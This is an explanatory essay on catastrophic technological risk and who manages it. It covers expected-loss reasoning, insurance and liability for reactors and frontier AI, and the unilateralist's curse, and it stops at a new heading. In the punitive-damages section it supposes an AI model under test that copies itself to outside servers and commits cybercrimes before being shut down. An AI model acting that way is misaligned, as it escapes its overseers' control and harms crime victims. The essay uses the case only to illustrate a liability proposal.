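# Why individuals, expert communities and governments each struggle to manage catastrophic technological risks alone

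## What makes a technological risk catastrophic, and who is supposed to manage it?

A catastrophic technological risk is a chance that a technology causes mass death or irreversible harm on a national or global scale, by accident or by misuse. Nuclear weapons were the first clear example. The earliest atomic bombs had about a thousand times the destructive power of other weapons, and hydrogen bombs multiplied that by another thousand. The United States bombed Hiroshima only six years after Albert Einstein's warning letter to President Roosevelt. Nick Beckstead and six colleagues begin *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with this history. They then discuss newer technologies that they thought could do comparable damage, including engineered pathogens, artificial intelligence and geoengineering, which is the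 deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate (for example, cooling it by putting sulphate particles into the atmosphere).

Private individuals and companies decide what to build and buy, experts judge what might go wrong, and governments make the rules. Since the early 2000s, several writers have argued that none of these groups can be trusted to handle the worst dangers alone. Testing that argument requires a few definitions and some idea of how much is at stake.

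### Where the line falls

Definitions of "catastrophe" vary. Richard Posner, a US appeals court judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, proposed a very narrow one in a 2004 book. According to Jonathan Wiener's (2005) review, Posner counted only events that would threaten all human survival, which excluded even the influenza of 1918, with its 20 to 40 million deaths. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) used the related term "existential risk", which covers human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

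The definition at the start of this section is wider. It would include an engineered virus that killed 30 million people, or a nuclear war that ruined two countries but no others. It would not include the Bhopal disaster of late 1984, when a pesticide chemical leaked from a Union Carbide plant in the Indian city, killing several thousand people and injuring nearly two hundred thousand. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) called it the worst civilian technological disaster in history, but it was local, and the rest of the country could still send doctors and investigators.

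Economists compare dangers by their expected loss, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a house has a 1 in 100 chance of a fire that would do $200,000 of damage, the expected loss is $2,000. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides, as when a factory saves money on filters and its neighbours breathe the smoke. A global public good, such as a lower risk of a pandemic, benefits everyone in the world whether or not they paid for it. Suppose a country with a twentieth of the world's people spends $1 billion on disease surveillance, which spares the world $10 billion in expected harm, spread evenly. The country's own people get about $500 million of that benefit, so the country loses about $500 million on a programme that benefits the world by ten times what it cost.

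Calculating expected loss requires a probability, though, and for many technological dangers nobody has a good one. Deep uncertainty means that neither past frequencies nor an agreed model gives a reliable figure. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck, in *Living in the world risk society* (2006), drew the idea from a 1937 article by John Maynard Keynes, who gave the example of the price of copper twenty years ahead, about which "we simply do not know". Baruch Fischhoff (2005), in *Thinking about the indeterminate*, gave a more familiar example. In the days after the 11 September 2001 attacks, many American travellers drove instead of flying. Historical statistics showed that driving was much more dangerous per mile, but they dated from before terrorists had used airliners as weapons, and a reasonable person could doubt that they still applied.

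It is easier to estimate an upper limit for the risk of human extinction from natural causes than from technology. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, and Beckstead and Ord calculated that if the natural extinction risk were 1 in 500 per century, the chance of surviving this long would be below 2 percent, so the true risk is probably smaller. Technologies that are a few decades old, or do not exist yet, have no comparable track record.

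### The $200 billion sum

The Oxford brief by Beckstead and others nevertheless tries to put a price on the danger, using a short calculation.

They assumed that world output, then about $70 trillion a year, would never grow. They discounted the future at 3 percent a year, so that a dollar of output next year counts for about 3 percent less than a dollar today. An unending stream of equal yearly amounts is worth one year's amount divided by the discount rate, so all future output is worth $70 trillion ÷ 0.03, or roughly $2,300 trillion, which they rounded down to $2,000 trillion.

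For the probability they turned to a 2008 conference on global risks in Oxford, whose participants had put the chance of a technologically induced global catastrophe within a century at more than 10 percent. Spread evenly, 10 percent a century is 0.1 percent a year. Last, they supposed that the catastrophe would destroy one tenth of the value of civilisation. That gives:

0.001 × 0.1 × $2,000 trillion = $0.2 trillion, or $200 billion a year.

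This figure was about 0.3 percent of world output at the time. It is the value of removing the whole risk, so a measure that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $20 billion a year.

World output is measured, and an error of a few percent in it would barely change the $200 billion estimate. Growth and discounting matter more. If output grew by 2 percent a year, the divisor would be 1 percent instead of 3 and the estimate would triple, so assuming zero growth is cautious. A discount rate of 6 percent with no growth would halve the estimate. The estimate is also proportional to the probability of catastrophe and the share of value lost, and either could be badly wrong. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 1,000 per century instead of 1 in 10, the estimate would fall to $2 billion.

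The result therefore depends heavily on the 10 percent figure, which is also the least certain number in the calculation. It comes from the opinions of people who attended a conference on global risks, who were not a random sample. That same year, Beckstead and Ord, two of the brief's contributors, warned readers not to take the answers to a different survey, of leading AI researchers, at face value. The respondents were experts in building AI systems, but not necessarily in forecasting how those systems will affect society, and only 29 of the 100 researchers had replied. A subjective probability also reflects how confident somebody feels rather than a measured chance.

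The sum also gives no separate weight to the dead, only to lost output. Posner instead priced lives, at a deliberately low $50,000 each. He counted 12 billion of them (6 billion people then alive and, arbitrarily, 6 billion descendants), for a total of $600 trillion. Wiener pointed out that at the $7 million per life that US agencies used for health regulations, the people then alive would alone come to $42,000 trillion. The seventyfold difference comes almost entirely from a choice about values.

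Fischhoff found the weak point in all such calculations when he asked how anybody can know that society is doing too little about these risks if nobody knows how big they are. I think most economists would say this objection defeats the $200 billion figure, or at least reduces it to an illustration. A more modest claim survives if we run the calculation backwards. If a catastrophe would cost $200 trillion, a programme costing $1 billion a year pays for itself once it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by 1 in 200,000, or about 1 in 2,000 over a century. Nobody can prove that a given programme does this, but anyone who calls the programme a waste must believe that its effect is smaller still, and that belief needs evidence too.

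This reasoning cannot extend to ever smaller probabilities. Wiener observed that the smaller the probabilities we consider, the more catastrophes we can imagine, until there are too many to rank.

### Three groups, and what "alone" means

Individuals and companies make most of the everyday choices about technology, including what to develop, what to sell and how much to spend on safety. This group includes frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time. Expert communities are the scientists and engineers in a field and their professional bodies. They usually know the most about how a technology could fail. Governments legislate, license, inspect, pay for research, command armies and sign treaties. A person can belong to more than one of these groups. For example, a company's virologist may also advise a ministry.

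Here, a group "acts alone" when it makes the decisive choices without binding checks, information or support from the other two groups. No group is ever completely isolated, since companies are subject to laws, ministries hire scientists, and scientists spend public money. The US Atomic Energy Commission, the government body at the centre of early American nuclear policy, is a fair example of acting alone. It dealt with engineers and power companies all the time, yet Morone and Woodhouse reported that many people had come to regard its policy-making as badly flawed because it lacked outside scrutiny.

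In a case study printed with Beckstead and Ord's chapter, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh noted that a single nation, or even one wealthy individual, could in principle decide to deploy geoengineering. An individual would need aircraft and staff, but could still make the decision alone, and it would affect the whole planet.

### Where the argument comes from

Posner's *Catastrophe* is an early statement of the case. According to its jacket, responsibility for averting catastrophe cannot rest with scientists, nor with politicians and other policymakers "ignorant of science". Posner wanted lawyers, economists and psychologists to work on the problem alongside physical scientists, and his proposals included a catastrophe review for new scientific projects and an international agency for bioweapons. These proposals carried some extra weight coming from Posner because, as Wiener remarked, the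 law-and-economics movement he helped to found had often warned against regulating what markets could handle.

Beck went further in a lecture at the London School of Economics in February 2006. He argued that science, business and politics are supposed to guarantee rationality and security, but their usual methods no longer work on global risks. The public then starts to see these institutions as sources of danger, and ordinary people are left with decisions they have no means of making. Beck's example was genetically modified food, where the "responsible consumer" has to decide at the supermarket shelf a question that experts could not settle.

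Beck also distrusted calculations like the one above. In his view, risk does not reduce to probability times harm, because some people have far more power than others to define what counts as a risk and who will bear it. This objection has some merit, since somebody chose both the one tenth in the Oxford brief and Posner's $50,000. But it is hard to see how a finance ministry could decide between vaccine research and reactor inspections without some rough multiplication of that kind, and Beck did not offer a substitute.

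In its 2014 brief, the Future of Humanity Institute argued that protection against a global catastrophe is a global public good, so markets provide too little of it. Governments do not make up the shortfall, it argued, because the costs of regulation fall on a few industries that lobby hard, while the benefits are spread across everyone, including people who are not yet born and cannot vote. The institute criticized experts much less, and proposed funding them and giving worried scientists an anonymous way to report safety concerns. Posner's sentence names scientists and policymakers but not companies. Of the three works, only Beck's lecture accuses all three groups, and Beck argued from examples without systematically comparing cases.

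Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were already in use as coolants when anyone first suspected that they might harm the ozone layer. The chemists Rowland and Molina proposed the idea in 1974, some forty-five years after the coolant was discovered. For Beck, this showed how little advanced societies know about what they do not know. Yet even though nobody had foreseen the danger, governments later agreed to phase out CFCs under a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, which Wiener counted among the successes of collective action.

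### Can societies wait and learn?

The argument for acting in advance depends on the claim that, for some dangers, people cannot rely on trying things, noticing the damage and changing course. If they could, there would be much less reason to worry about who manages catastrophic risk.

In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016), a law professor at Duke University, argued that the better reason for precaution against rare catastrophic risks is that we cannot learn from experience with them. Many defenders of precaution appeal instead to uncertainty, saying we should hold back because we do not know that a technology is safe. But that is true of every new technology, including the harmless ones. An uncertain danger may need only monitoring if small accidents would reveal it, but even an unlikely one needs prevention if the first accident could be too destructive to learn from.

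Elsewhere Wiener is an enthusiast for learning. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, recommended regulation that adapts as evidence comes in, through scheduled reviews every five or ten years, safety boards that study crises and near-misses, and licences that start with a few users of a new drug or vehicle and widen with experience. Local and regional disasters fit this scheme. Wiener made an exception only for extreme risks that might end civilisation or all life, because they are too rare to teach anything beforehand and too destructive to teach anything afterwards. (Wiener added a psychological reason, that people struggle to feel concern about harm on such a scale.)

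Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, made the classic case for the other side in *Trial Without Error*, a letter of 1 April 1979, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that trying to eliminate risk makes people less safe. "Without error there is no learning," he wrote, and a rule that forbids any trial without a guarantee against error would have stopped the steam engine. He argued that such a rule would also preserve the dangers of older technologies.

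The slogan rests on an argument about resources. Vastly more harms are possible than ever occur. Guarding against all of them costs so much that small firms drop out and innovation slows, leaving protection to a few large organisations. When something unforeseen happens, these organisations all respond in the same way, which may be wrong, and the money that could have paid for recovery has been spent on precautions against other harms. Wildavsky preferred resilience, the capacity to overcome difficulties after they occur. In an Econlib article, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky argued that prevention succeeds only if people know what the harm will be, how probable it is, and how to remedy it without making matters worse. Resilience requires much less foresight because it depends on wealth, knowledge, communications and capable organisations, which are useful against almost any harm.

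The historical record supports Wildavsky's view of ordinary accidents. Beckstead and Ord, who worry a great deal about extinction, conceded this, noting that over 150 years British incomes rose more than sevenfold and life expectancy doubled from about 40 to 80. Those figures already reflect the harm from every industrial accident and polluted river in that period, but not the potential harm from a catastrophe that has not happened.

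Morone and Woodhouse listed four things that can make trial and error go wrong for regulators. A trial may expose the whole globe. The damage may be irreversible. It may take decades to show, as it did with the pesticide DDT, for which persuasive evidence of harm took some twenty-five years to accumulate. Or there may be too many possible sources of harm to watch, such as the sixty thousand chemicals then in commercial use in the United States. They expected to find a poor safety record but found a surprisingly good one. American civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe, and even at Three Mile Island the average radiation dose within fifty miles was less than 1 percent of a year's natural background. They thought part of the explanation was a strategy of allowing trials while protecting against the worst at the outset, erring on the side of caution, and testing deliberately to find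 mistakes while they are still small. They admitted that luck might also explain the record, or that some harms had yet to appear. The record also covers only the United States, so it excludes the leak at an American company's plant in Bhopal, India.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks and must become central. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, which makes it unwise to rely only on aligning the models (making them behave as intended) or keeping them from people who would misuse them. They also expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. If so, institutions have some time to adapt. This argument is persuasive for harms that arise through hospitals,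 courts and offices, where adoption is slow and mistakes come to light. It is weaker for deliberate attacks, because a small group can use a dangerous tool without waiting for a profession to reorganise.

The two camps agree more than their slogans suggest. In his letter, Wildavsky accepts precautions against the "most likely or most dangerous" evils and says that nuclear power would need limits if it ever came to dominate the energy industry. Wiener insists that precautions can themselves cause catastrophes. Both Wiener and Beck mentioned the invasion of Iraq, which its planners justified partly as a way to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Wiener worried that the war might lead more people to become terrorists and that biological weapons might go missing in the chaos.

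Wildavsky is right about failures that are local, become apparent early and leave others able to repair the damage, which covers most reactor faults, chemical leaks and everyday AI errors. Wiener is right about extinction and irreversible global harm. Large-scale geoengineering may belong in this second group, since Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that stopping it suddenly could bring catastrophic warming. But these are also the cases in which prevention is hardest to design. In his review of *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky's 1988 book on the subject, Martin Katzman notes that anticipation works well for familiar technologies with limited consequences but is difficult or impossible for unfamiliar ones.

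Some disasters fall between these extremes and would kill millions but leave a working civilisation behind, such as an engineered pandemic on the scale of the 1918 flu. Survivors would learn from such a disaster, so the case for acting early rests on the number of deaths rather than on the inability to learn. Resilience helps a great deal, but much of it has to exist before the outbreak. The Future of Humanity Institute recommended monitoring to detect new pathogens early and investment in general-purpose vaccines and antivirals. Somebody has to pay for these measures years ahead, without knowing whether they will ever be needed, and most of the benefit goes to other people.

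## Why do people and companies buy too little protection?

People do pay for protection they may never use, as households do when they renew their fire insurance every year without expecting a fire. They do so less reliably when the loss is very unlikely, and hardly at all when most of the benefit goes to strangers. Companies also buy too little protection because they cannot lose more than they own.

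### Unlikely losses

People tend to judge how probable an event is by how easily an example comes to mind. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic, and it helps to explain why a televised plane crash frightens travellers more than the statistics warrant. Wiener argued in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that the same habit leads people to overlook a catastrophe that has never happened, because nobody has seen footage of it or met a survivor. Besides this "unavailability", Wiener described mass numbing, in which concern fails to keep pace with the number of possible victims and may even fall as the number rises.

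The two errors multiply. If someone treats a 1 percent chance of 100 million deaths as a 0.1 percent chance, and cares about those deaths only as much as 1 million deaths would deserve, the danger seems a thousand times smaller than it is.

In a series of laboratory studies, Slovic and colleagues (1977), in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, found that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. This is odd because large losses are the ones a household cannot cover from its savings. One explanation they discussed was that people refuse to protect themselves at all against a loss once its probability drops below some threshold.

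An experiment with real money found something stranger. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, asked people to bid for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities ranging from 1 percent to 90 percent. A fair price is the loss times its probability, so $3.60 at 90 percent and 4 cents at 1 percent. Average bids came close to the fair price except at 1 percent, where the bidders split into two camps. Some bid nothing and others bid far more than 4 cents. The experimenters then raised the loss to $40 and kept the probability at 1 percent. The split was still there after 50 rounds, McClelland and colleagues reported, and it matched what researchers had seen outside the laboratory, where people seem either to dismiss unlikely hazards or to worry too much about them. (At 1 percent a round, there is about a 60 percent chance of getting through 50 rounds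 without a single loss, so experience is a poor teacher even here.)

The same pattern appears when the stakes are much higher than forty dollars. In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012) used large sums and very small probabilities, and again many people would pay nothing while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the experimenters made the probabilities ambiguous, fewer people paid nothing and the rest offered more. Deep uncertainty may therefore increase demand for protection rather than lead to neglect, at least once somebody has pointed out the danger. In all these experiments the researchers told people about the risk before asking for a bid, whereas Wiener's worry is about dangers that never come to people's attention. The results therefore support a narrower claim, that private demand for protection against rare losses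 is erratic, and one household's excess protection does not help a neighbour who bought none.

Some of this neglect may be reasonable. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, proposed that people weigh costs and benefits sensibly but have to spend time or money to find out how likely a rare event is. Suppose a homeowner faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a landslide that would cause $100,000 in damage. The expected loss is $100 a year, and a geologist's survey might cost several times that, so it is reasonable for the homeowner not to look into the risk. If this explanation is right, insurers or state regulators could fix much of the problem by doing the research once and publishing the results.

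### When the benefit goes to everyone else

Better information would not make people pay enough for a global public good, though. If every dollar spent on a pandemic-detection programme spared the world $10 of expected harm, spread evenly over 8 billion people, a donor who knew this and gave one dollar would get back $10 divided by 8 billion, or about a billionth of a dollar. Even for a donor who cared about a thousand friends and relatives as much as themselves, the benefit to the whole group would be only about one ten-thousandth of a cent. A rational person who cares about friends and family would therefore keep the dollar, and so would everybody else, although each of them would be better off if they all paid.

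People who care about strangers donate, and some donate a lot, but their donations have to make up for everyone who doesn't. Nobody would expect donations to pay for an army or a sewer system either, which is largely why taxes exist.

Beck's complaint is more about the position individuals are in than about their psychology. In the 2006 lecture, he used "tragic individualization" to describe the plight of people who no longer trust science, business and politics to control global risks and must cope with them alone. The shopper in Beck's example can at least avoid buying genetically modified food, but people can't make a virus laboratory on another continent safer through what they buy.

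Beck probably overstated the breakdown of trust, since most people still board aircraft and take prescribed medicines without checking the engineering or the trials. His description of individuals left to deal with risks alone fits catastrophic risks better, even for people who trust the experts completely. Someone who fully believes an expert report on engineered pathogens can stockpile masks and food, which might help one household, but can't buy anything that would make an outbreak less likely.

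### A company with $10 billion to lose

A company that runs a reactor or trains an AI model can make an accident less likely, and it employs risk managers. One might therefore expect it to make better decisions about protection than a volunteer bidding for protection against a $4 loss.

Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, reviewed the research in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) and found that managers share many of consumers' biases, although older firms in industries that have already had a disaster tend to handle rare risks better. Managers also answer to investors every quarter and stay in a post for only a few years, so any accident their safety spending prevents would probably have happened after they left. Start-ups are even worse placed, because founders are unusually optimistic, and the one who moves fastest to build a dangerous product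 may well be the one who most underestimates the danger. Competition between developers adds to the pressure to spend less on safety.

Even a rational company would spend too little on protection, because of the judgement-proof problem. Suppose a company has $10 billion in assets and its product has a 1 percent chance each year of doing $1 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion a year. The company's expected loss is only 1 percent of $10 billion, or $100 million a year, because after paying out $10 billion it is bankrupt and the remaining victims get nothing.

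Now suppose an engineer proposes a safety measure that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk. Society's expected loss would fall by $5 billion, for a net gain of $4 billion. The company's own expected loss would fall by only $50 million, so it would reject the measure. It would pay at most $50 million, a hundredth of what the measure is worth to society. That fraction is the company's assets divided by the harm, so the company has reason to pay for a smaller share of the benefit as the possible disaster gets worse.

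The threat of a lawsuit normally makes companies careful. Wiener calls it underdeterrence when that threat loses its force because the damages would far exceed what the defendant could pay, or because the disaster might destroy the courts too.

The economist Randolph Beard noticed that safety is cheaper for a company that expects to go bankrupt, because victims would otherwise have collected part of the money it spends on safety in court. For rare disasters the discount is tiny, about $5 million on a $1 billion bill in the example.

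Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric made the more important point that owners who lose a company also lose its future profits, and Trout takes this up. That larger loss can make protection worth buying. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, far more than its physical assets were worth. If the owners of the company in the example stood to lose $300 billion, a 1 percent chance of ruin would cost them an expected $3 billion a year. Halving that chance would save them $1.5 billion, so they would buy the $1 billion measure even if no law required it. They would still turn down a $2 billion measure that society would want. The wish to survive can also reduce spending on protection, because a start-up that expects to run out of money long before it has an accident will put its cash into growth instead.

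Trout cites strong evidence from environmental liability that the judgement-proof problem occurs in practice. This includes Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas drilling, which also found that compulsory insurance helped.

Trout expected frontier AI developers to buy too little protection mainly because they could not pay for a large accident, but concluded that other causes mattered more. Trout considered a liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers would cover for a single company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions in mid-2025 and could have paid. Several smaller developers probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed more money from investors after an accident. Trout put more weight on the race for market share and the founders' overconfidence, and asked whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would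 behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. Trout's answer, that they would not, is plausible but rests on intuition.

But catastrophic harms are much larger than $20 billion. If a disaster caused $1 trillion in losses, a company with $300 billion in net assets would bear less than a third of them. So Trout's conclusion holds for the kind of large accident that insurers already cover, such as an airline crash or an oil spill, but not for a pandemic.

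### How American law insures reactors

In the 1950s, utilities would not build nuclear reactors without a limit on what an accident could cost them, and insurers would not offer enough cover. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price–Anderson Act, which it has extended several times, most recently in 2024, to the end of 2065.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how the Act limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. Reactor owners take on all liability to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to work out which supplier was at fault. Each plant site must carry the largest private insurance policy available, now $500 million. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, for a pool of about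 $15 billion. A 5 percent surcharge can bring the total to roughly $16.3 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability. Congress would decide whether to pay anything more, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

Collecting the full pooled payments would take six or seven years, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year.

The system has worked as a way of compensating people after a modest accident. During the Three Mile Island emergency, insurance adjusters gave money for living expenses to families who had left their homes, and some families later returned what they had not spent. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. No American accident has yet reached the second layer.

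The Act is less effective as a deterrent. If an accident used up the whole $16.3 billion, the owner of the damaged reactor would contribute about $166 million, or 1 percent of the total, the same as the owner of a reactor two thousand miles away. The premium for the policy that pays the first $500 million averaged $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor. Owners still have reason to be careful, because an accident could destroy a plant worth billions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also requires them to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up the site, but none of that money goes to the neighbours.

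The law also caps the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima accident, which involved three reactors, has passed $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. For a similar accident at an American plant, liability would be limited to $47.8 billion, a little over half that amount. Critics call the difference a subsidy. Supporters answer that victims are assured of compensation and probably get it faster than through ordinary lawsuits. That is a good argument for the insurance and the pool, but the objection to the cap remains, because the industry still pays nothing for harm above the limit.

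The gap is wider for some new designs. A reactor of under 100 megawatts is not part of the pool and needs at most $74 million of insurance. The federal government covers further damage up to a total of $560 million, which is the limit on liability.

### Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

One possible remedy is to make companies legally liable for more of the risk they create. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, has proposed doing so through punitive damages, which a court orders on top of compensation. Suppose an AI model under test copies itself to outside servers and commits several cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims might be owed a few million dollars. Under Weil's proposal, the court would also consider how closely this failure was related to one that could have caused an uninsurable catastrophe, and would charge the developer for having run that larger risk. The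 developer would then pay for the near miss, rather than for a catastrophe that might leave no developer to pay or court to collect.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raised four objections to this use of punitive damages. American courts have never awarded them this way, and doing so may violate the constitutional right to due process. Suitable near misses may be hard to find. Judges' and juries' estimates of the link between a small accident and a huge one would vary wildly. Finally, a company might decide that spending on good lawyers is a better investment than spending on safety.

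Punitive damages for near misses are also limited by what a company can pay. Suppose the company with $10 billion has a near miss once in ten years, and the court takes everything it owns. Its expected loss from near misses is then $1 billion a year. If the $1 billion safety measure halved near misses as well as catastrophes, it would save the company about $550 million. That is eleven times the old incentive, but still less than the measure costs. Punitive damages therefore work best where near misses are frequent or the defendants are very rich.

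*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposed copying the nuclear model for frontier AI. Developers would be liable for any event that causes a catastrophe or easily could have. Their liability would be strict, meaning that victims need not prove carelessness, and exclusive, meaning that nobody else would be liable. It would also be capped, and developers would have to insure against it. The insurance must be compulsory because a judgement-proof company has no reason to insure against damages it could never be made to pay. Once insured, the company pays a yearly premium for the risk of disaster, and the insurer can lower that premium if it sees the company taking more care.

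If the company in the example bought $20 billion of insurance cover at a fair price, it would pay 1 percent of that, or $200 million a year. It could also still lose its own $10 billion, which brings its total expected loss to $300 million. The measure that halves the risk would therefore save it $150 million but cost $1 billion. The measure breaks even only when the cover reaches $190 billion. That is close to the cap of about $200 billion beyond which, Trout guessed, a further increase would no longer make developers more careful. Private insurers could not provide that much cover. All American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of spare capital, barely more than the harm from this one accident.

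So premiums alone will not get companies to buy enough protection. Insurers can also inspect companies, demand particular precautions, pay for safety research and refuse to sell a policy. When the law forbids a company to operate without insurance, a refusal is a far bigger threat than a higher price. Because an insurer does not pay for the precautions it demands, it might insist on a $1 billion measure that saves the insurer only $100 million.

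### When insurers reduce the danger

Insurance can make people careless because someone else will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout's 2025 study finds that insurers do enough to outweigh this problem only under rather demanding conditions.

Insurance should work best at reducing harm that is large, sudden and suffered by outsiders. Customers stop buying a product that injures them, so insurers have less to add, but people living downwind of a factory have no such power. Studies of pollution insurance fit this account. Cover for frequent small leaks seems to have done little good and sometimes encouraged carelessness, while cover for rare, severe accidents such as leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm.

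Liability should be strict because, when victims must prove negligence, an insurer can save money by helping the company look careful. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who kept damning findings hidden.

Trout also wanted a specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by the companies it covers, or a single pool with no competitors. A lone insurer keeps the benefit of the safety research it pays for, whereas competitors could copy the results and undercut its prices. Mutuals have the best record, and the nuclear industry's mutual requires its members to join a system of peer inspections. But a mutual of AI developers would have a weakness that may not show in the nuclear record. The companies that own it would also have to pay for the $1 billion measure, so they might apply the old calculation when making the insurer's decisions.

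The legal requirement to carry insurance should cover only the few companies at the frontier and only catastrophic harm, with policies of perhaps $2 billion or more and no exclusions for attacks on infrastructure or for biological and nuclear harm. A broader requirement of about $100 million would lead insurers to sell cheap policies and learn the odds only as claims came in. The rules should also bar captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to insure only itself, because a captive would overlook every risk that its parent overlooks.

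These conditions will not arise on their own. Insurers told Trout that they would charge 6 to 10 percent of the sum insured for policies of a few hundred million dollars, and Trout expected the market to fail for policies much above $500 million. A government would therefore have to push the developers to form a mutual insurer, or force insurers to share the risk.

It would also have to believe that insurers can price something that has never happened. Their record is better than one might expect, with some awful exceptions. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected one serious accident in about 400 years of reactor operation, while the leading government-commissioned report estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents showed that the insurers had been closer. But before September 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in commercial policies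 at no extra charge, and then faced $32.5 billion in claims. Trout concluded that insurers handle dangers well if they have thought of them, and badly otherwise. Trout's study compares cases and theories, and does not measure how much safer insurance would make AI. Insurance also did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, whose owners already had a specialist insurer.

### Harm that no court can reach

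Liability insurance only covers what somebody could sue for, so it has the same gaps as liability law. One gap is harm spread thinly across many people. If many AI products together wore down the news business, each reader would lose a little, and nobody could work out how much each company owed. Another is harm that takes years to appear. Workers breathed asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the great wave of lawsuits came decades later, when some of the responsible firms no longer existed and it was too late for premiums to change how they had behaved. There is also nobody to sue when the cause can't be traced, as might happen if a new virus appeared near several laboratories.

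Deliberate attacks are a further problem because terrorists cannot buy liability insurance and would not want it. Lawmakers or courts could make the company whose product a terrorist used liable, but insurers have struggled wherever criminals adapt to policyholders' precautions.

The last gap is a disaster that leaves no court to sue in, or nobody to bring the case, so any penalty has to come beforehand. In the paper on uninsurable risks, Trout suggested that governments should charge AI developers a fee each time they train a model above a certain size, and spend the money on safety research. The fee would depend on how likely experts thought different disasters were. To encourage honest answers, the government would pay the experts using a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than the respondents as a group predicted. Developers would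 also take part in the survey, though their answers might not count towards their own fees.

In theory, this fully corrects the incentive. If the company with $10 billion were charged for the full expected loss, it would owe $10 billion a year, so it would adopt the safety measure at once or go out of business. But the scoring method rewards experts for reporting what they believe, and those beliefs may be false. If they put the yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 100, the fee drops to $100 million. That equals the company's own expected loss without the fee, so the company again rejects the engineer's safety measure.

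## Can one careful company or researcher hold back while others go ahead?

Liability, insurance and fees change what one company stands to lose, but they don't settle what a careful company should do when several others could build the same dangerous technology. If it holds back, someone else may honestly misjudge the danger and go ahead. It may also decide that holding back would achieve nothing because a rival will build the technology first anyway, and so join the race even though it would prefer that nobody did.

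### One misjudgement is enough

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier in Australia, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, expecting them to provide some hunting and do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this story to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. When many well-meaning actors can each take a harmful step on their own, someone tends to take it, because only one of them has to misjudge the harm.

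Suppose 20 laboratories could each publish the recipe for a dangerous virus. Publishing would do more harm than good, but each laboratory has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it would do more good. If n actors each err independently with probability p, all of them judge correctly with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the 20 laboratories, that is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent, so the recipe will probably get out even though each laboratory has a 95 percent chance of judging correctly.

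The calculation assumes that the laboratories err independently. Scientists who read the same journals tend to make the same mistakes, and if all 20 laboratories always erred together, the chance would fall back to 5 percent. For real groups, the chance is somewhere between the two figures.

In a model by Bostrom and colleagues, the chance of misjudging an act depends on how harmful it is. Each actor estimates the act's value with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the act's true value is −1, on a scale where a typical error is 1, each actor has about a 16 percent chance of mistaking it for a good idea. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50 percent with four actors and 97 percent with 20. If the true value is −3, the chance with 20 actors is less than 3 percent. The curse is therefore mild when an act is clearly harmful and worst when the harm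 is small compared with people's errors, which can be very large under deep uncertainty.

The actors in this model underestimate the act's value as often as they overestimate it, so they aren't biased towards action, and none of them is greedy or reckless. A group's average estimate tends to be good, but whether anyone acts depends on the most optimistic member's estimate.

Until the late 1970s, for example, only four governments were known to understand how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Then the staff of the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it. They knew this might help other countries build the bomb, but thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm by shielding policy from public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to tell whether the staff were wrong.

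### Deferring to the group, and what it costs

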